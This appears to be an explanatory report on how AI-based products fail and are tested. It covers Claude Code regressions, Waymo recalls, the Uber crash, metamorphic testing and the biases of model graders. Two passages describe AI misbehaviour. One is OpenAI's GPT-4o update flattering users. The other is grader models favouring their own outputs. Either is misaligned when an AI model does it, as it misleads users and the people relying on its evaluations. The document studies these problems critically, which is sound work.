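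Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the instruction internally for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it had chosen, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

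While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. In one evaluation, the brevity instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The postmortem does not give the number of tasks in this evaluation. A team that runs many evaluations should expect a few scores to fall by chance, so a 3% drop in one of them is not overwhelming evidence that the limit did harm. But chance is less likely when two models show the same drop, and removing a sentence from a prompt takes very little effort. Harm is also plausible because a model allowed only 25 words between steps has less room to work things out.

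InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites a Reddit user who reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had withdrawn the word limits. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise" but not the word limits, so both accounts may be correct. InfoQ also treated the user's success with a workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of better output is weak evidence.

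The remaining change was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long Claude reasons before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic changed the default from high to medium and explained the change in a message inside the program. In its tests, medium effort had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" for most tasks.

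Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 the company restored the high default because users had said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower it for simple tasks.

Here the tests measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users. A small average loss can be serious if it falls mainly on the difficult tasks people most need help with. Evaluating the model's answers could not have shown how customers would weigh a worse answer against a shorter wait. Anthropic could have found out by asking them, or by changing the default for a small group first.

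Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. InfoQ also reported on an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first and that its reasoning had become shallower.

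Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied to the analysis before Anthropic published its postmortem. He said that one recent change had hidden Claude's reasoning without reducing it. This could explain why some sessions seemed to contain less reasoning, but not why Claude edited files sooner. The analysis could not identify the causes, but it found a change in behaviour that fits the faults Anthropic later described.

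Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of each line. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent would get a longer trial period and reach users gradually. The company also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

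### Why the checks passed

| Change | Days until the first fix or full reversal | Main reason the checks missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 5 | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Misrouted requests | 30 | Evaluations were noisy and did not run continuously on the live service |
| Corrupted output | 8 | Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes |
| Lost next token | About 10 | The fault appeared only under certain server conditions |
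| Lower effort setting | 34 | Tests showed the loss, but Anthropic misjudged users' preferences |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | 15 | The fault needed an idle session, and staff often used other versions |
| Brevity instruction | 4 | The chosen evaluations did not show the loss |

Four of the seven changes (the misrouted requests, the corrupted output, the lost token and the repeated clearing) were ordinary mistakes in code or configuration. In most software, such mistakes would cause a crash or a plainly wrong result. Here the model still produced fluent text, so users saw only somewhat worse answers. Engineers then looked for the fault by scoring answers, which is slow and noisy. It is usually easier to check directly which server received the request, which tokens the calculation returned, or what the harness sent. These checks are conventional tests with exact right answers, and the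 incidents are a good argument for writing more of them.

Catching the problem with the GPT-4o update required a new kind of evaluation, but the brevity instruction reduced coding performance, which Anthropic was already trying to measure. A broader or more sensitive set of coding tasks could therefore reveal the loss, and eventually one did.

Several faults also depended on conditions that the tests did not reproduce. Many of Anthropic's employees were using versions with new features or internal experiments, so their daily use, which is supposed to catch such faults, tested a slightly different product.

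The repair times suggest that a fault is easier to find when it affects everyone and follows a single obvious release. OpenAI could undo one update, while Anthropic had to separate several overlapping changes. The routing fault also affected less than 1% of requests for most of August.

### What companies leave out of their reports

These postmortems are good evidence of how failures happen. One example is enough to show that a fault can get past code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use. But seven changes from two companies can't show how often this happens. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and one was bad enough that the company publicly reversed it. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from those figures, because they don't know how many smaller updates OpenAI made or how many had problems that it never announced.

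Anthropic published detailed figures on how many requests went to the wrong servers but didn't report how much worse the answers were. A 16% share of misrouted requests could mean that many people got useless replies, or that they got replies only slightly worse than usual.

Companies also choose which details to disclose. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the A/B test or the testers' unease. OpenAI disclosed both three days later in a fuller report, where it wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers had been more concerned about tone and style.

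The New York Times later gave a less flattering account, summarised by The Decoder, in which the team responsible for the model's behaviour found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management went ahead because users in the A/B test came back more often. In both accounts, OpenAI trusted the A/B test over its testers, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was, which affects the remedy. OpenAI needed a better test if the testers had only a vague feeling, but mainly needed to listen to them if they named the problem.

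Neither company has published figures showing that the new checks it promised catch more faults. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, and the following April its evaluations missed a 3% decline for weeks. The first remedies concerned servers and the later decline came from a prompt, so Anthropic did not quite break its promise. But the case shows how easily a team can strengthen its tests in one place and miss a similar problem in another.

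Finally, all three episodes came to light largely because people read the model's output and complained. Many features that depend on a model have no such readers. InfoQ quoted a user who said that a drop in quality is obvious when a person is working with Claude but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. Similarly, the clinic's patients never see the label on their message, so a patient whose emergency the feature has marked "routine" knows only that nobody has called back yet.

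## Driverless cars: recalls and a crash investigation

When a driverless car makes a mistake on a public road, passengers, police and other drivers can see it. US law also requires companies to report safety defects they find in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and to recall the affected vehicles. For a driverless car, the recall is usually a software update. The reports are public and contain dates and counts that companies seldom have to publish about chatbots.

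Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs several thousand robotaxis in US cities. Their software uses models trained on data to recognise objects and predict how they will move. In 2026 the cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and did so again after a recall meant to stop it.

### The road closures of 2026

According to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone. Five similar entries followed on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve how it learned of and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with construction under way.

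These 13 entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo wrote the report and also mentions unspecified "other events" in it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver.

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and returning cars to freeways on June 25, according to the amended report it sent to NHTSA on July 2. By June 29 it had updated every affected car capable of driving itself.

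Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove past cones into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car came up to a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety", including the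 safety of construction workers, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

The following week Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, and on November 19 it filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting remedy for that problem by the end of the month, so it kept its cars off freeways. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on November 6.

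### What the June remedy changed

In the June report, Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. A test set of labelled road scenes can reveal a failure to recognise construction zones. But software that recognises the cones and still treats another hazard as more urgent could score perfectly on that test set and drive through them anyway. Finding that fault takes a test of the whole system, with a closure and a competing hazard in the same scene.

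The remedy addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in that situation. Waymo also made changes outside the car's software to better identify planned closures and to let its remote staff help more when a car entered one.

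Neither version of the report describes how Waymo tested all this, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank in both.

The records also do not show exactly which cars had the remedy when they failed in the autumn. The later incidents involved fifth- and sixth-generation systems, but the June recall covered only the fifth, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* pointed out. Any fifth-generation car that failed had almost certainly received the remedy or a later release that replaced it, so some of the 11 incidents very probably happened in cars that Waymo had already repaired. Those cars may have failed because the remedy was too weak, because a later release undid part of it, or because the new closures differed from the old ones.

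The remedy may still have helped. There were 13 recorded entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. But the fleet was larger by autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would need the total number of closures the cars passed in each period, including those they handled correctly. The recall reports don't include those totals.

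### What recall reports show about testing

An earlier recall does mention testing. In late 2025, Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then set off again before the lights went out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links this to software that Waymo released between August 20 and early November that year, and records that the company installed a fix after "successful validation". The report does not describe the validation.

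On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was in place.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the faulty releases were in use for about 11 weeks, while the period after the fix lasted nearly a year. Even if the fix had cut the weekly number of incidents by three-quarters, slightly more than half of them would still have come afterwards. The inquiry is still justified, because a car that stops for a school bus should stay stopped, and new violations should not keep occurring after a fix that passed validation.

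A recall report is good evidence that a fault got past whatever tests the manufacturer ran. It also establishes when the manufacturer knew about the fault and when it acted. The report can't show which tests the manufacturer ran before release, or how many other faults those tests caught. The manufacturer writes the report and can include only the incidents it knows about.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of quality for the same reason. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) lists earlier Waymo recalls over flooded roads, towed vehicles and pole-like objects. A company that examines its cars' recordings closely will find more defects than one that doesn't, so it may file more recalls.

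### Why road closures are hard to sample

A closure is a temporary change to a road, so a car's stored map may be wrong just when it matters. Closures also differ from one another in many ways at once. Suppose a tester describes each one by these features:

| Feature | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Cones, barrels, barriers, signs only | 4 |
| Where it begins | Ramp, left lane, right lane, whole road | 4 |
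| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog | 3 |
| Who directs traffic | Nobody, a worker, an officer on foot, a patrol car | 4 |
| Nearby traffic | Light, heavy, stopped | 3 |

Even this short list gives 1,728 combinations. By the rule of three, a 1% bound on the failure rate for each combination would take about 300 tests without a failure, or more than half a million tests in total. The software surely handles many combinations the same way, and a team could skip most of those if it knew which they were.

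Even then, the table leaves out the order of events. At the intersection where the collision happened, the officer gave directions and then became hard to see. A test set of still scenes, some with a visible officer and some without, would not contain that sequence. To test it, someone has to think of it or have a program generate it.

These combinations come up rarely in ordinary driving, and when one does, it often comes up several times. The 13 entries in the June report happened on only three days, with seven on May 18. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so engineers can probably learn far fewer than 13 distinct lessons about closures from these entries.

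Shared software also lets a good fix reach every car within days. But an engineer who corrects how the software handles the three situations that caused the recorded entries can't assume the next closure will resemble any of them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its 2019 report is the fullest public account of a driverless-car failure.

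The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. That was enough time to stop. The software then kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
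| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its recent positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated an object with no history as stationary. Once a "vehicle" or "bicycle" had some history, the software assumed that it was following its lane. Neither assumption fit Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, so the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

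The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The investigators found that its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so it designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while checking the danger. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking to stop it from interfering with Uber's own system.

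The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber was relying on the operator to catch the software's mistakes, and both the operator and the software failed that night.

Ordinary unit tests could easily have passed here. A test that gave the path predictor a new object labelled "other" and checked that it predicted no movement would have passed, because the designers intended that behaviour. A labelling test would have recorded some errors, but it would not have shown that each change of label erased the evidence of movement. The failure appears when the parts run together on a sequence in which somebody walks slowly across several lanes.

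That sequence is common, unlike some of the Waymo closures. People cross roads between crossings every day, so even a small set of ordinary street scenes would have contained examples, though someone would have had to score the predicted paths to find them.

Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software. The new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it. Any team with recordings of a failure can build a useful regression test like this, though this one covers only one pedestrian on one road.

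### An 82% reduction and a recurring failure

Waymo's cars have driven far more miles than Uber's ever did. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Rivers cites another Waymo figure, 95% fewer serious crashes.

These results are compatible with the recalls. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, or 82% fewer. If each of the 13 spring entries into construction zones had added an injury crash, the total would have been 193, which is still 81% fewer. Failures in a rare situation barely change an average over that many miles, and entries that hurt nobody aren't counted in it.

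The danger to construction workers depends on how often a car that reaches the cones at a freeway closure drives through them. The 13 entries in 270 million miles average about one for every 20 million miles, but most of those miles had no freeway closure in them. The rate at closures could therefore be high even though the average per mile is very low.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. Even if the incidents were independent, a sample that small is compatible with a chance of up to 24% that the next one ends in a collision, so California's regulator was right not to wait for a collision.

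The 82% figure deserves some caution because Waymo produced it and has an interest in the result. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021, so outsiders can check Waymo's side of the comparison fairly well. The figures for human drivers are harder to check because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, and an analyst has to decide which drivers, roads and cities are comparable. Different reasonable choices could move the figure by several percentage points, but only a very large error would turn an 82% reduction into none.

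## Experiments on judging outputs without a known right answer

A test needs a rule for deciding whether an output is right, and often nobody has one. Testers call this the oracle problem. Anyone watching a driverless car go through the cones into a closed lane can see the mistake, but a wrong label on a patient's message looks the same as a right one.

For ordinary code, a programmer can usually work out the right answer by hand or find it in the specification. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) explains that this fails for a model fitted to data because people use such models where no specification exists, and anyone who could write one would have written an ordinary algorithm instead. Likewise, the clinic wouldn't need its model if it had a program that could always determine whether "urgent" was the right label.

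Free text is even harder to judge, and Huo and colleagues add that whether a reply is acceptable depends partly on the reader. A nurse may accept a summary full of abbreviations that would confuse a patient.

Many teams rely on experts to judge outputs one by one, but experts' time is expensive. Researchers have tested cheaper methods that catch some wrong outputs without defining the right one.

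### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate to each other. If a calculator gives 3 for 5 − 2, it must give −3 for 2 − 5. A tester who couldn't subtract could still run this check on a million pairs of numbers. The general form is:

```
if   R_in(x1, x2)           # the two inputs are related in a chosen way
then R_out(f(x1), f(x2))    # the two outputs must be related in a chosen way
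```

Here `f` is the program under test. For the clinic's inbox, changing a patient's name should not change the label, and adding "I can't breathe" should not lower it:

```
for message in old_messages:
    renamed = change_name(message)
    assert label(renamed) == label(message)

    worse = message + " I can't breathe."
    if label(message) == "urgent":
        assert label(worse) == "urgent"
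```

Nobody has to label the old messages, so the clinic can use its whole archive and generate more messages from templates. But each relation holds only for suitable inputs. If Maria writes that she is pregnant, changing her name to Mark makes the message nonsensical. Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases that mentioned pregnancy, prostate cancer or other sex-specific conditions before swapping patients' genders.

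*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and judging whether a text was positive or negative. The models violated the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. The violation rate for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

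The researchers read more than 900 of the violations and judged about 62% to be real faults. False alarms came most often from rewrites that changed the input too much or too little. One rewrite meant to add a small spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others arose because the software comparing two answers did not recognise different ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the tool used in these experiments, gives false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A team should therefore read a few dozen violations of a new relation before letting it block a release.

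Cho and colleagues also reran each violation nine more times. Only 28% recurred in every run, and nearly 40% appeared in half of the runs or fewer. They concluded that random variation was not a major concern, which seems generous, since a test that fails half the time would normally be considered flaky.

Even a real violation may be hard to fix. A failed test of ordinary code leads the programmer to a particular place in the code, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie in the billions of numbers inside the model. The clinic can change its prompt or harness but probably can't repair the model.

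### Consistently wrong answers

A model can pass a metamorphic test by being wrong both times. If the clinic's model labelled every message "routine", it would pass both of the tests above, even on messages that now end with "I can't breathe".

Cho and colleagues could measure how many wrong answers the tests caught because their original inputs had known answers. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The tests therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers, and about one in eight of those on questions about a passage. In a further 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which may reveal a fault that checking the original answer would miss.

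Results for the medical model MedGemma in Gourabathina and colleagues' study show the same weakness. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the original cases, at 74%, but no kind of rewrite lowered its accuracy by more than four points. Qwen2.5 started at 90% and lost 16 points when the language became more colourful, so a test of consistency alone would favour MedGemma.

What the test catches depends heavily on the choice of relation. Changing the name on the message about the glucose meter would leave its label as "routine". Rewriting the message in standard English ("My meter has shown HI since last night and I am urinating constantly") might well change the label to "urgent". The test can't show which label is right, but the differing labels would bring the message to a nurse's attention.

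### Property checks

A property check looks for something that every acceptable output must have. The clinic's harness already contains one, because `parse_label` rejects anything except the two allowed labels. Suppose the clinic also asks the model to quote the patient's words that justify each label. The harness can then check that the quotation exists:

```
assert label in ["urgent", "routine"]
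assert quoted_reason in message
```

This check catches an invented quotation immediately. But the model could label the diabetic patient's message "routine", quote "prob the cake" from it as the reason, and still pass.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports how well a few simple checks caught bad outputs in two tasks. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted information from 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients, and the researchers judged 27 of its outputs bad. Three checks, on length, required fields and personal details, caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones. A language model checked for personal details, and ordinary code did the other two checks. In the second task, writing product descriptions, four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones.

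Properties can also concern what a model has learned. Jarma and colleagues took 17 testable properties from a popular statistics textbook and tried them on 59 probabilistic models. These models are statistical programs, not language models, and they estimate an unknown quantity, such as the concentration of organisms in a liquid, and the uncertainty of that estimate. One test generates artificial data from a chosen value and checks that the model recovers it. Another checks that the data change the model's estimate at all.

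For every property, the researchers found at least one model that passed and one that failed, though they made some of the faulty models themselves. They then ran each of 123 tests 200 times, and only six gave varying results. Tests of programs that rely on chance need not be flaky if the oracle allows for reasonable variation.

The researchers also inserted faults with a standard mutation tool, which has 161 operators for changing code, such as one that replaces multiplication with subtraction. Most of the roughly 3,800 altered models crashed before any property check ran. Those that passed the checks gave almost the same estimates as before, and most of the properties never failed on an altered model.

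These properties are meant to catch faults, such as an unsuitable assumption about the data, that let a program keep running while it produces believable but wrong estimates. Standard mutation operators don't create such faults, so a mutation score is a poor guide to whether a test suite would detect them. Jarma and colleagues suggest adding operators that change a model's parameter values. The clinic could do something similar by deleting "within the hour" from the prompt and checking whether any test fails.

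### Disagreement among people

Where no property settles the matter, somebody has to judge the output, and people disagree. Suppose two nurses separately label the same 200 messages. Each marks 20 as urgent, but they agree on only 12 of those. They also agree that 172 messages are routine. Kappa subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

```
agreement          = (12 + 172) / 200            = 0.92
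chance agreement   = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9       = 0.82
kappa              = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)  ≈ 0.56
```

Agreement of 92% sounds reassuring, but 28 messages looked urgent to at least one nurse, and the nurses disagreed about 16 of them.

Physicians also disagree with each other. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, individual physicians agreed with the majority vote of three physicians on 90.5% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.69. If the 90.5% is an average over the same three physicians who set the majority, one of them dissented on about 28% of decisions, because each split vote has one dissenter among the three.

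People also change their criteria as they read outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine practitioners judged a model's descriptions of people and organisations named in tweets. As they graded, they added criteria and reinterpreted old ones, which the researchers called criteria drift. One participant discovered rules that the prompt did not contain. Another wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a newer tool, Attune, that helps people derive their scoring criteria from outputs instead of specifying them in advance.

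Drift can be an improvement or an overreaction to a few odd outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question about experts and lay users who added criteria on formatting and readability after seeing outputs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbots' answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to trust an answer because it cited many sources, without asking whether the sources were genuine or relevant.

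The clinic's nurses could read about 50 messages together, argue over the hard ones and write down what they decide. They should then label a new sample independently, calculate kappa, and have a third person settle the disagreements. They should also redo any labels made before the criteria changed.

### How a grader works

A grader is a language model that scores another model's output. Suppose the clinic's feature also drafts replies to patients. The staff write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient when to call an ambulance". The harness sends the grader each message with its draft and one criterion, and the grader answers yes or no. Staff then label a random sample of the same drafts without seeing the grader's answers. They compare the two sets of labels to count how often the grader accepts bad drafts and rejects good ones, and use these error rates to correct the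 pass rate on the drafts that nobody read.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders with human labels in a study of about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, the graders agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of this gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

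The graders differed much more on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, with kappa ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a team should test graders on its own task before choosing one.

Metamorphic tests work on graders too. Reversing the meaning of a criterion should reverse the verdict on the same reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this on 1,000 medical conversations with replies from two models, Gemma and Llama. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The grader seems to have judged the reply's general quality more than whether it met the stated criterion.

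### Bias towards position, length and a model's own output

Some teams ask a grader to choose the better of two outputs, but its choice can depend on which one it reads first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four graders 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 reversed its verdict in 55.6% of pairs on one set of long texts.

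Norman and colleagues measured how far each grader's choices departed from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro departed by only 0.2 percentage points, but Qwen 3 8B departed by 19, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. This average can hide many reversals, because a grader that favours the first output in some pairs and the second in others can still choose each position half the time.

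Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when rerun, yet both were strongly biased by position. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

Evidence on whether graders favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their graders. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people called two answers a tie and the grader picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Both results can be right if length matters mainly when the answers are otherwise close. The graders also differed, with GPT-4o-mini favouring longer answers 11 points more than people did and two smaller models favouring them slightly less than people did.

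Graders may also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 graders on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained no commas or a piece of code passed a given test. On the coding criteria, most graders wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 did so 20 times as often, but it was also the most accurate grader on this task, at 97%, so the ratio probably compares two small error rates. On the criteria for written instructions, the effect was statistically clear for only two graders.

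On a set of medical conversations, self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own outputs when grading, shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to this bias. For the written instructions, a majority vote among five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a simpler explanation for much of this. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them. The researchers compared how often a grader voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's wrong answer to the same question. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. However,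 their experiments used head-to-head comparisons and mostly older models, and Pombal and colleagues report that the effect they found remains after controlling for difficulty. So some self-preference looks real, though smaller than early studies suggested. The clinic can easily avoid most of it by using a grader from a different model family.

### How a grader's errors distort a pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader that accepts 30% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones. Suppose it scores 1,000 of the clinic's draft replies:

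| True pass rate | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 60% |
| 75% | 675 of 750 | 75 of 250 | 75% |
| 90% | 810 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 84% |

The grader makes a poor feature look better and a good one look worse. An improvement from 50% to 90% appears as a rise of only 24 points. If the clinic knows the error rates, it can reverse the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

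```
true rate = (measured rate − bad accepted) / (good accepted − bad accepted)
          = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30)
          = 0.50
```

The clinic has to estimate the error rates from human labels, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies any mistake in those estimates. With labels for 100 good and 100 bad drafts, the corrected 50% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and running the grader on more drafts doesn't reduce that. If the staff labelled 200 random drafts without using the grader, the uncertainty would be about 7 points.

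Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on public votes between chatbots was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A weaker grader can still help find bad drafts and check every change within minutes.

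Another correction starts from the pass rate that people gave the labelled sample and adjusts it by some fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rate on all the drafts and its pass rate on that sample. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), this method performed better when the grader was poor. But Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased if the labelled sample contains an unusual share of bad outputs, for instance because staff chose suspicious drafts to label.

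A grader's error rates can differ between two versions of a feature, so measuring them once and using them for both can distort a comparison. Fiedler tested this with two models' answers to biology questions. One grader could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but did noticeably better on Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with apparent confidence. The clinic's staff need to label drafts from both versions before trusting a corrected comparison.

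## Experiments on finding edge cases

A grader or a nurse can judge only the outputs a team collects, so somebody still has to find the inputs on which a feature fails. A test-set score is little help in finding them, because models with the same score can fail on different inputs.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently on other inputs. One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, β − 1/D, and very different epidemics can share it:

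```
β = 0.3, D = 10:   0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day   (30% infected at the peak)
β = 0.7, D = 2:    0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day   (4.5% infected at the peak)
```

A forecaster with only the early data has no way to choose between them.

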